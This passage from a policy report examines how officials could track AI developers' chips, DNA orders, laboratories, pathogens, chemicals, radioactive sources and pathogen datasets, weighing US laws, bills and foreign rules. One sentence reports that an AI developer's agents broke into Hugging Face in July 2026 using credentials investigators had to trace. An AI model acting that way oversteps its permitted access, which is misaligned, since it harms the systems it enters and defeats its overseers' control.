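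Other critics worry about losing sales. Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman, argues in Townhall that extra requirements will drive foreign customers to Chinese chips. He compares the bill with a 1998 law he voted for, which restricted satellite exports. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and Congress took nearly 15 years to reform the law. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

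The comparison has limits. Huawei's growth came before any tracking requirement and happened inside China, where the bill is meant to keep American chips from going. Tiahrt also says reform of the satellite rules was slow because they were written into law, so the government could not adjust them. The June text would let the Secretary waive the chip requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice. To do so, the Secretary would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips. That test is demanding, but meeting it would be easier than passing a new law.

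### The bill's place in the defence package

Congress passes a defence bill every year, so sponsors often attach other measures to it. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026. That version had no comparable chip provisions, according to Kasanmascheff, so it evidently did not include Huizenga's June amendment. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, over unrelated disagreements about Iran and military spending.

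The Chip Security Act survived in the Senate's version of the defense bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article shared by Senator Banks' office, reported in July that a package of amendments from the bill's managers would include the act. By November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* described it as already part of the Senate version. The scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive then increased support for the act in both parties.

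Eastland reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Act, after House and Senate leaders had agreed. Her anonymous sources describe the changes to the Act as minimal. In early December negotiators had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it, so the optional register, the reporting duty and the deadlines could differ from the June version.

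### Checking a domestic developer's stock

The Act would do little to verify what AI developers hold inside the United States. Its requirements apply to chips exported to a foreign country, or transferred within or between foreign countries, and Huizenga's text does not direct the Secretary to apply them to chips in the United States. The Act could therefore cover an American developer's cluster in Malaysia but would not cover its cluster in Texas.

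Domestic checks would also have to show which building a chip is in. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a supporter of location checks, described their aim as being able to tell which country a chip has gone to, which an overseer of a domestic developer already knows. Timed signals are poorly suited to identifying a building, because round-trip times from any landmark to two data centers 30 km apart differ by at most 0.3 milliseconds, and ordinary network delays can easily hide that difference. Overseers would have to rely mainly on audits, with signals as a cheap way to notice chips that have stopped responding or moved to another region.

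Congress would therefore have to amend the Act to require developers and data centers to declare their chips, with serial numbers and addresses, so that inspectors had a list to sample from. The first declaration would have to cover chips already installed. Congress would also have to authorize inspectors to enter American data centers, preferably without notice, and change the test from whether a chip has reached a forbidden country to whether it is at its declared address.

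Inspections need not be expensive. Suppose inspectors visited 20 large sites four times a year and checked 300 chips each time, at ten minutes per chip. That would take 4,000 hours a year, or about two full-time employees, plus travel and time to follow up on missing chips. Getting legal access and a complete list would probably be harder than counting the chips.

An inspector could check what the chips were running by sampling time in the same way, choosing 300 chip-hours at random from the past month and asking the developer to show what each chip was doing. If the developer had falsified 1% of its records, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, that 1% is 720,000 chip-hours, enough for about 10²⁴ operations. The inspector would still have to recognise the false entry. Until chips have trustworthy meters, the inspector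 would have to do this by comparing the entry with power readings, network logs and the accounts of the staff who ran the job.

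## DNA, pathogens and laboratory equipment

Biological work is harder to sample than a rack of numbered chips, so overseers watch a few points that much of it passes through: orders for synthetic DNA, the machines that make DNA, and stocks of the most dangerous pathogens. Governments wrote the rules for these points with universities and biotechnology companies in mind, but AI developers now have ties to laboratories too.

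Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. The model tested more than 36,000 reaction compositions over six rounds of experiments, though people still had to keep the laboratory running. The ingredient cost of a benchmark protein fell from $698 to $422 per gram, or about 40%.

In November 2025, OpenAI also led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up that does laboratory work. The next month, OpenAI published experiments in which the start-up's scientists tested GPT-5's suggestions for improving a routine cloning procedure. Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it would open its own automated materials science laboratory in Britain.

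None of this work is dangerous in itself. For an overseer, the companies differ in who has the records. Google DeepMind would know what its own laboratory contains, while OpenAI might have to ask Ginkgo for that information.

### Screening DNA orders

A laboratory that needs a gene usually sends its sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and ships it. Screening takes place between order and shipment. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when the chemical synthesis of poliovirus showed that the technology could be misused. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and suppliers used it voluntarily.

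In 2024 the US government made screening a condition of life-science research funding (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*), but it relied mainly on suppliers to attest that they complied. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced that framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that the new policy came 15 months after the deadline in President Trump's executive order.

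Under NSTM-6, anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from an "Adherent Supplier". The Department of Health and Human Services will publish the list of these suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. An order then goes through several steps:

1. The supplier verifies the customer's identity.
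2. If the order is at least 50 nucleotides (letters of genetic code) long, the supplier sends it to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
3. The screener checks the sequence, using a list and an algorithm that NIST maintains.
4. If the screener flags the order, it reports it directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier reports any concern that it cannot resolve.
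5. The supplier keeps the records for at least eight years.

The long retention period helps more with investigating an attack than with preventing one. If a suspicious organism appeared in 2033, investigators could still find out who had ordered related DNA in 2028.

The policy also changes who decides which sequences are dangerous. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that the 2024 framework initially had suppliers check stretches of 200 nucleotides for matches to federally regulated agents, excluding sequences that also occur in unregulated organisms. From 13 October 2026, the definition was to include any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if it did not come from a regulated agent (Texas A&M University, 2025). Suppliers would have had to judge what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram,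 2026) reported on 2 October that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised for this. NSTM-6 came 23 days after the October deadline and assigned NIST to define dangerous sequences, which should keep suppliers from reaching different conclusions about the same order.

A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. The government can also sue under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. NTI says that one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. A university therefore has good reason to route all its DNA purchases through one office, which would give inspectors a single set of records.

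The requirements take effect in phases over 340 days, so the policy should be in full force around 11 October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays several specialists' reactions from a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work in so little time. NIST's duties under the policy depend on available funding.

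Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the policy too, but objects that orders below 50 nucleotides escape screening and that a customer can divide its purchases among suppliers. Cloud providers face the same problem when a developer splits a training run among them. A common reporting office could help in both cases. Screeners' direct reports to the FBI partly serve that purpose, but they cover only orders that a screener has already flagged.

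Writing for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on DNA screening, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) say in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that they no longer consider screening of gene-length orders sufficient by itself. They also say they would give it a lower priority if technical progress made it less robust. Their view deserves some weight because Sentinel has long championed screening.

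Screening software also needs regular updates. A study in *Science* in October 2025 found that some sequences redesigned with AI could evade the software that suppliers used. Screening companies issued fixes before the study appeared.

### Benchtop synthesizers

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the user's laboratory, so no supplier sees an order. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines, and NSTM-6 also covers their use. A new machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, and may work offline only to a limited extent, under conditions that NIST has verified.

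The synthesizer would send each sequence to the screener and start only after receiving approval. This is much stronger than any rule in force for AI chips. Proposals for chips that stop working without a valid licence are still at the design stage, whereas the DNA policy requires a comparable lock on synthesizers sold to federally funded laboratories. A synthesizer is also easier to lock than a chip, because the screener can tell from the sequence what the machine is about to make.

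Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies only to new machines. This is the policy's weakness, because laboratories already own unlocked machines, and a well-kept one can last for many years. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines but does not require them to, so unlocked machines will probably remain in use into the 2030s.

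An overseer of an AI developer would want to know whether the developer or its contractors have one of these older machines. Manufacturers know who bought the machines from them, but a machine may have a new owner by now. Monrad and colleagues think benchtop synthesizers need to be secured and write that, as far as they can tell, nobody works on the problem full-time.

### Laboratories without federal money

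NSTM-6 is enforced through federal grants, so it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. Frontier developers are among the best-funded private companies in the world. One could use its investors' money to build a biology laboratory, buy DNA from a supplier that does no screening and install a synthesizer without a lock, and the policy would not apply.

Some developers have federal contracts, but the policy applies to life-science funding, so it presumably does not cover a contract to supply chatbots to a government department. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends using federal procurement to enforce screening. A screening condition in contracts for AI services could apply to developers that never seek a research grant.

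The duty is less clear for a contract laboratory that has, for example, one federal grant and ten private clients, including an AI developer. NTI describes the duty as falling on the recipient of the funding, which suggests that the laboratory must use certified suppliers for everything it buys. The laboratory might argue that the duty covers only purchases for the funded project. Agencies could settle this in their guidance. The broader reading would cover much private work at little extra cost, because the laboratory would need an account with a certified supplier anyway.

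Even then, the supplier might not learn that the developer is involved. A supplier that checks only the laboratory placing the order will identify Ginkgo but not OpenAI. Cloud providers address the same problem by asking customers whom they sublet to. A DNA supplier could similarly ask a contract laboratory to name its client, though many clients would want that kept confidential.

Many major synthesis companies already screen orders voluntarily. Those that sell to both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, and Esvelt hopes they will. A developer that buys from a well-known supplier will therefore probably have its orders screened whether or not the law requires it. But suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and NTI points to the policy's preamble, which acknowledges that responsible companies have had to compete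 with those that skip safeguards.

A separate federal policy on risky research has a similar limit. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which the White House science office approved on 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for experiments that could make a biological agent substantially more dangerous in specified ways. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, institutions with federal life-science funding must also monitor certain research that the government does not pay for. An AI developer's project could therefore come under review at a funded university, but would not in the developer's own laboratory if that laboratory took no federal money.

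### The Federal Select Agent Program

The US Federal Select Agent Program applies regardless of who funds the work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run it jointly. It regulates roughly 60 named pathogens and toxins that threaten people, animals or crops, including the agents that cause anthrax, plague and Ebola. Possessing one without registering is a crime for private companies and universities alike.

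To register, a laboratory has to list the agents it will hold, the rooms where it will keep and use them, the work it plans and the people who will have access. It must also appoint a "responsible official" to answer for compliance. Registration lasts up to three years, and the laboratory has to amend it before adding a new agent or room.

The FBI checks each person who will have access to regulated pathogens and toxins against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. People convicted of serious crimes and nationals of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, among others, may not handle them. For the most dangerous of these, known as Tier 1 agents, the employer must also assess whether staff are suitable and continue to monitor them for warning signs. No comparable check exists for the staff who run an AI developer's largest clusters.

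The FBI also checks any individual who owns at least half of a registered company. An AI developer is an organization, not an individual, so officials could register a laboratory it owned without having any reason to examine the developer.

A registered laboratory keeps an inventory of the agents it has in long-term storage, with the source and location of each and a record of who removed it, when and why. It also records everyone who enters the areas where it holds agents. It needs approval before sending an agent to another laboratory and must report a theft, loss or release immediately. Because microbes multiply, the access records are more useful than the vial count.

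Inspectors may arrive without notice, look at any site where regulated work takes place and copy the records. Proposed chip audits would need new legislation to give inspectors the same powers over data centers.

The program's main weakness is that it depends on a list. The virus that causes Covid-19 is not on it, although some laboratory-made hybrids of that virus are. The list also omits organisms first made after officials last revised it. Hindustan Times reports that in August 2026, researchers from Stanford University and the Arc Institute published AI-designed genomes for 16 working viruses. These viruses infect bacteria and could help develop new treatments. They also show that researchers can now make viruses that have never existed in nature or appeared on any list. If such a virus threatened people, the program would not cover it until officials added it.

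A laboratory that holds no listed agents does not have to notify the program that it exists. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* notes that unlicensed American laboratories have operated until someone found them by accident. In Reedley, California, a city code officer found one in December 2022 after noticing a garden hose running into a building that was supposed to be empty.

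A list has the advantage that a laboratory can find out in minutes whether it has to register. The July 2026 research policy instead covers any biological agent that could produce certain dangerous results, so institutions have to evaluate all their life-science projects against its criteria. That standard is harder to escape but much slower to apply. It would also be a poor basis for criminal charges, because two competent biologists could disagree about whether an experiment met it.

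### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

Congress could extend screening to private customers. The broadest proposal is S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, sponsored by Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Cotton introduced it on 29 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, and would set up a programme at NIST for testing biosecurity tools. Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* adds that it would apply to every company selling to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests to check compliance.

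NTI names H.R. 10197 as the House's bipartisan bill on the subject. It is probably the bill from Representatives Pfluger, a Republican, and Houlahan, a Democrat, that ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes as narrower than the Senate's. NTI sees strengths in both the House and Senate bills and wants sponsors to combine them. The combined bill would cover DNA suppliers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines, and would give the Commerce Department one year to issue binding rules.

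Both bills will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them. NTI's target therefore falls early in the next Congress, when sponsors would have to introduce a new bill. If it became law in March 2027, the rules could come as late as March 2028, about five months after NSTM-6 takes full effect. Until then, private laboratories would remain outside mandatory screening unless a state acted sooner. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* mentions a California bill, AB 1864, with similar aims.

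Mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis has unusually wide support. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) is an open letter of 3 June from scientists, technologists and former White House officials. ChinaTalk reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind backed mandatory screening in an open letter that month. It adds that screening places little burden on AI developers, since most of it falls on synthesis companies. AI executives' support for duties on suppliers is therefore not evidence that they would accept similar duties themselves.

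In October 2024, Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and buyers of synthetic DNA. The guidance was formally weaker than NSTM-6 for publicly funded research and no stronger for private work. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act with binding screening duties.

British law is stronger on laboratories. Anyone who plans to genetically modify organisms in a contained facility must first notify the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, of the premises, whether or not the work is publicly funded or involves listed dangerous agents. An AI developer that opened a private laboratory in London to modify harmless bacteria would have to declare it. EU countries have similar rules, but American federal guidelines on such work bind mainly institutions that receive federal research funds. Separate British legislation requires holders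 of listed pathogens and toxins to notify the Home Office.

Hopkins argues that if suppliers must screen to sell in the United States, many foreign companies will do so to keep their American customers. That is plausible for exporters but not for companies that sell only at home. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, and a customer there could use one that does not export.

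### How much AI helps a novice

One reason to guard laboratories and DNA orders is that designs are easier to obtain than the skill to use them. The best direct evidence on whether AI supplies that skill comes from a randomized trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. It assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of standard laboratory tasks using either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% in the group without it.

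Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, a large effect in either direction remains possible. A rough 95% confidence interval for how likely AI users were to finish, compared with the others, runs from about a fifth as likely to almost three times as likely. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

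The models date from mid-2025, and their successors are considerably more capable. RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. If bad advice held people back, a more accurate model might help them more. A better model would help less with practical skills that people learn only by repetition, and the trial does not show how much a lack of those skills held people back.

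The trial also did not test the arrangement most relevant to AI developers, in which a model directs an automated laboratory or works with trained staff. OpenAI's experiment at Ginkgo came closer, but it had a different purpose and no comparison group. It showed that a model could improve a laboratory process, but did not measure how much a person intending harm would gain. For monitoring, these results suggest that physical access still matters a great deal, and that access to automated equipment may come to matter more than a user's own skill.

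### A duty on developers

Suppliers can report their orders and customers, but not everything a developer has. A developer might use four laboratories that buy from six suppliers, and the developer would know that the laboratories were all working for the same company, but no supplier would. Monrad and colleagues expect contract research companies and automated laboratories to become useful points of control, and Sentinel is starting a programme on them.

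The American schemes differ in which laboratories and agents they cover, but none is designed to tell officials what an AI developer uses.

| Scheme | Covers a privately funded laboratory? | Covers agents not on a list? | Identifies the AI developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSTM-6 | Not directly | Yes, if NIST counts the sequence as dangerous | Only if the developer is the customer |
| July 2026 research policy | Only at institutions with federal life-science funding | Yes | Not by design |
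| Select Agent Program | Yes | No | Only if the developer is the registered laboratory |
| S. 3741 | Yes, through its suppliers | Depends on the rules Commerce writes | Only if the developer is the customer |

A law could fill the last column by having each developer file a short declaration with four parts:

- laboratories that the developer or its affiliates own or operate, with their addresses and the type of work;
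- outside laboratories that carry out biological experiments for them, and whether an AI model can submit experiments there without a person's approval;
- benchtop synthesizers at any of these sites, by model and serial number, including older machines without a lock;
- any select agents that these laboratories hold for the developer's projects.

The list of outside laboratories would probably add the most, because no existing scheme collects it. It would let the FBI see that flagged orders from two unrelated laboratories were for the same client. The question about automatic submission matters because checks on customers do not stop an AI system from using its own developer's account. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators had to work out which credentials the agents had used. If a similar incident involved a model with access to an automated laboratory,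 officials would need to know within hours which laboratory to call.

The entry for select agents would mostly repeat information the Select Agent Program already has, but it would connect the agents to the developer. Officials could compare the declaration with other records. If a manufacturer's sales records showed that a laboratory had bought a synthesizer it did not declare, they could ask where the machine went. A false declaration would carry its own penalty, making it easier for officials to act against a developer for hiding a laboratory, even before anyone can show what happened inside.

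A declaration would do nothing about a person who uses a finished model at home, or about a laboratory with no connection to a developer. If it applied only to frontier developers, it would also miss many of the companies most likely to own a laboratory. Specialized biology models generally need far less than 10²⁶ operations to train, so the 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²³ for them. The duty to declare would work better if it also applied to any company that trained a biological model above a lower threshold of this kind.

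### The cost to ordinary research

Biologists already complain about rules that take up time without making anyone safer. In *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight*, Gillum and Moritz warn that recent American policy risks overburdening institutions that have few resources and producing oversight that "looks thorough on paper". They wrote in October 2025, before NSTM-6. Esvelt expects the new policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers. A small college may have only one, who also has other duties.

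Screening can also delay legitimate research. Most flagged orders will come from legitimate scientists, some of whom study dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines. A week's wait for a routine piece of DNA can hold up an experiment and the staff running it. Verified screeners and a common list should reduce inconsistent decisions, but stricter standards could also flag more harmless orders. NIST could limit these delays by publishing how often each screener raises false alarms and how long suppliers take to resolve them.

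Declarations by AI developers would take much less work than declarations by biology laboratories in general, because they would cover few companies. Suppose 15 developers each used ten laboratories, and the entry for each laboratory took 20 hours to prepare and another 20 hours a year to keep up to date. The total would be 6,000 hours in the first year, or about three full-time employees across the industry. Applying the same duty to 50,000 biology laboratories would take two million hours, or about 1,000 full-time employees.

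The burden would still fall on some laboratories that do no dangerous work. A contract laboratory might have to answer a developer's questions about its freezers and machines, and a small one might turn the client away to avoid this. Developers would worry that a list of their laboratories would reveal their research plans to competitors, so the government would have to keep the list confidential.

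Congress could keep the burden low by requiring little information where the risk is low. A laboratory that makes a harmless protein from purchased ingredients might need only a line giving its name, address and type of work. Detailed questions would apply only if the laboratory had a synthesizer, held a select agent or let a model order experiments on its own. Congress could most easily add this duty to the disclosure statement in the FRONTIER Act, because large developers would already have to file it and keep it up to date.

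## Chemicals, radioactive sources and hazardous data

A laboratory that works for an AI developer may hold toxic chemicals or radioactive sources as well as DNA, and the developer's computers may hold data on dangerous pathogens. An overseer can check only some of these stocks with simple arithmetic.

### Material accounting

The formula for material accounting is:

unexplained difference = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing count

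If a laboratory starts the year with 12 radioactive sources, receives three and returns two to the manufacturer, it should have 13. If an inspector then counts 12, one is missing. This accounting method suits radioactive sources because they are separate objects with serial numbers. Their radioactivity also falls at a known rate, so a thief who replaced a source with a weaker one would risk discovery when someone measured it.

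Bulk chemicals are harder to account for because the inspector has to weigh them. Suppose a plant starts the month with 2,000 kg of a toxic chemical, receives 500 kg, uses 500 kg and then weighs 1,995 kg. The unexplained difference is 5 kg, but a scale with a typical error of 0.5% can be off by 10 kg on that much stock. An employee who stole 5 kg a month could therefore go unnoticed for a while. After a year, 60 kg would be missing, while the typical error in the yearly total would be only about 19 kg if the errors were random. The errors in the month-end stock weights between the first and last cancel out, because each month's closing weight is also the next month's opening weight.

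The employee could also record the stolen material as used, and the formula would balance. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* makes this harder by counting a chemical as consumed only if a reaction turns it into another chemical. Companies must account for any unreacted chemical as waste or recycled material. An inspector can then check whether the plant made as much product as the recorded consumption should have yielded.

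The formula does not work for organisms, which multiply, or for files, which staff can copy. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes can have about a billion descendants in ten hours, so a thief needs to take only a trace. If a laboratory starts with one dataset, records no transfers and ends with one dataset, the formula gives a difference of zero, however many copies staff have made.

### Radioactive sources

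The United States already uses material accounting for its most dangerous radioactive sources. The NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, runs the National Source Tracking System, which Congress required in 2005. The system covers the two most dangerous of the International Atomic Energy Agency's five categories of sources, and about 1,300 licensees reported to it when it began.

The Code of Federal Regulations section *Reports of transactions involving nationally tracked sources* requires licensees to report by the end of the next business day whenever they make, transfer, receive, dismantle or dispose of a tracked source. The report normally gives the source's manufacturer, model, serial number, material and strength. The sender also names the recipient and the expected arrival date, and the recipient files its own report, so officials can notice an overdue delivery. Every January, licensees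 compare their stock with the tracking system's records and correct any discrepancies. Separate rules require them to report a lost or stolen source much sooner.

An AI developer's affiliate might use a strong radioactive source to sterilise materials or to test how well chips withstand radiation. The system would record that source whatever the company's business and whoever funded the work. But the source would be listed under the licensee's name, so an official who searched for the developer would not find a source held by its subsidiary. Licensing rules partly fill this gap, because a company needs the regulator's written consent before control of its licence is transferred.

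The system does not track weaker sources, even if one company has many of them. It also does not show what a source is used for. Within those limits, it is a working model for a register of AI chips. When the NRC created the system in 2006, it required manufacturers to give each source a unique serial number and licensees to file an opening inventory, both of which a chip register would need.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

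The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires governments to declare certain industrial activities that could contribute to them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the convention's inspections. Every member government must submit a declaration each year (OPCW, *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025*, 2026).

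The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have few peaceful uses and face the strictest rules. Industry uses Schedule 2 chemicals in moderate amounts and makes many Schedule 3 chemicals on a large scale. The American thresholds for Schedules 2 and 3 are in BIS's *Activities Involving Schedule 2 Chemicals* and *Activities Involving Schedule 3 Chemicals*.

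| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity that counts | Production, processing or consumption | Production |
| Annual amount above which a site must declare | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 metric ton, depending on the chemical | 30 metric tons |
| Annual amount above which it faces routine inspection | Ten times the declaration threshold | 200 metric tons |

These thresholds are meant to identify industrial production, so they would miss most laboratories. A developer's laboratory that consumed 5 kg a year of a chemical with a one-ton threshold would reach only 0.5% of that threshold. Storing a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical does not count as an activity. A plant also does not add together the amounts from different activities. In an example from BIS, a plant that produces 800 kg of a chemical with a one-ton threshold and consumes 300 kg does not have to declare either activity.

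The system would reveal a developer that bought a large chemical plant. When a declared plant is sold, the rules on Schedule 3 chemicals require both buyer and seller to tell BIS no later than 30 days after the sale takes effect, and the buyer must identify itself. Importers and exporters must also report shipments above set amounts, even if they make no chemicals themselves.

A new toxic molecule might not appear on any schedule. When researchers used a drug-discovery model to design toxic molecules, some of the 40,000 candidates were previously unknown, according to Convergence Analysis. The Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not, but a laboratory that made a few grams of a new one would not have to file a routine declaration.

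Britain compiles its declarations from information that companies, universities and government bodies submit, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The OPCW's *Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), which covers its counter-terrorism work in 2025, does not propose a separate declaration for AI developers. It describes only plans to help governments understand the risks and opportunities of AI.

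### Consent or a warrant

The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* requires the government to ask a site's owner or operator for consent before international inspectors enter. The owner or operator may refuse for any reason or none. If they refuse a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative search warrant.

To get one, it does not have to suspect the company of anything. A judge must promptly issue the warrant if a sworn statement shows that:

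- the site has to report data and is subject to routine inspection;
- the OPCW selected it by the Convention's procedures;
- the inspection has a permitted purpose and stays within the limits on frequency and length.

Schedule 3 sites are selected for inspection at random, taking into account geography and what the sites have declared. American Schedule 3 sites and American sites that make certain unscheduled organic chemicals together receive at most 20 routine inspections a year.

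Another member government can request a "challenge inspection" if it suspects a violation. If the company refuses consent, the US government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause. The President can also deny any inspection that may threaten national security.

A similar arrangement could work for data centers, with a warrant available for any site that has to declare its chips. However, Congress would need to change the rule that bars inspectors from examining research data unless the Convention requires it. At an AI developer, that exclusion could cover training datasets, model outputs and safety tests, which may be the most dangerous things on the premises.

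### The lapsed chemical-facility program

A separate American program, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), did cover chemicals in storage. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2007, and facilities had to report listed chemicals they held above certain quantities or concentrations. By 2023, the department had classed about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk, according to *Chemical Security*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

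High-risk facilities wrote security plans to meet 18 standards, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years. The program also checked about 500,000 staff and unescorted visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist and found 13 matches, or one in roughly 38,000. The checks cost about $500,000 a year over eight years, or around $300,000 per match. That seems cheap if even one of the 13 was planning an attack, but being on a watchlist does not prove that someone was.

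The program's authority expired on 28 July 2023. Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reports that the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate. In September 2026, GAO found that the program was still discontinued, and Congress does not appear to have restored it since. CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* also describes it as lapsed.

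A small AI laboratory would probably have stayed below the program's thresholds, but a chip factory owned by a developer's affiliate might have exceeded them because chipmaking uses toxic gases. Today the department cannot use CFATS to require either one to report its stocks or admit an inspector. Environmental and emergency-planning laws still require many facilities to report hazardous chemicals, but they mainly address accidents.

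Restarting the program would take more than a vote in Congress, because the number of staff working on chemical security fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 a year later, and the old facility data are no longer readily accessible. GAO recommended offering voluntary watchlist checks in the meantime, but the department disagreed, partly because it no longer has the legal framework that supported them.

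### Data on dangerous pathogens

No American law appears to require companies to register a dataset because it could help someone design a pathogen. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked for a study of the risks of training generative AI on pathogen data that the government funds or owns, according to Convergence Analysis, but imposed no controls on the data itself. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies expect biological AI tools to keep needing large datasets, which makes those datasets a possible point of control.

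Researchers have since proposed such controls. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed a call to keep increasingly capable biological AI from causing harm. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares the plan to government protections for sensitive health records and notes that most biological data would stay open.

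The most detailed version comes from Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what an AI model could learn from the data:

- Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data, which would have no restrictions.
- Level 1 covers general patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.
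- Level 2 covers traits such as host range in viruses that could cause animal pandemics.
- Level 3 covers traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans.
- Level 4 covers changes that make potential human pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms.

Some experimental evidence supports controlling data. When the developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, the models performed worse on tasks involving viruses. Researchers then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting unseen viral sequences and variants of the Covid-19 virus that escape immunity.

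The same result shows how easily someone can undo an exclusion if the excluded data are available. Axios points out that nobody can recall data from the open web, so the proposal concentrates on new data. A developer that had already downloaded older sequences could keep using them.

For especially sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments, where scientists run their code on the data inside the environment and only checked results leave. The weights of a model trained on high-hazard data would also stay inside. OpenSAFELY in England already handles health records in a similar way, but such systems are unproven for large AI training runs, which might need special clusters or help from cloud companies.

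This arrangement would also produce the access logs that an overseer needs instead of a count. Software could flag an unusually large download or one made a week before an employee leaves. Decoy files could expose an intruder, because legitimate users would have no reason to open them. Hidden marks could help trace a leaked dataset, though editing often removes them at present.

The levels could turn out to be wrong. They are based on the assumption that data on what a virus does are especially dangerous, but some models predict a virus's fitness from its genetic sequence alone. If these models improve, Level 1 data could become much more sensitive. Restrictions could also slow the response to an epidemic, so Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for any pathogen causing a major outbreak. This would help only if officials acted within days.

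Other proposals grade access to the AI tools themselves. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a January 2026 framework from NTI, a non-profit that works on biological and nuclear threats, that bases checks on users partly on the tool's risk. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, recommends removing the most hazardous content from training data and letting verified scientists see some less hazardous material. It adds that nobody has yet systematically deployed the necessary identity checks for AI biosecurity.

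### Safety tests and export rules

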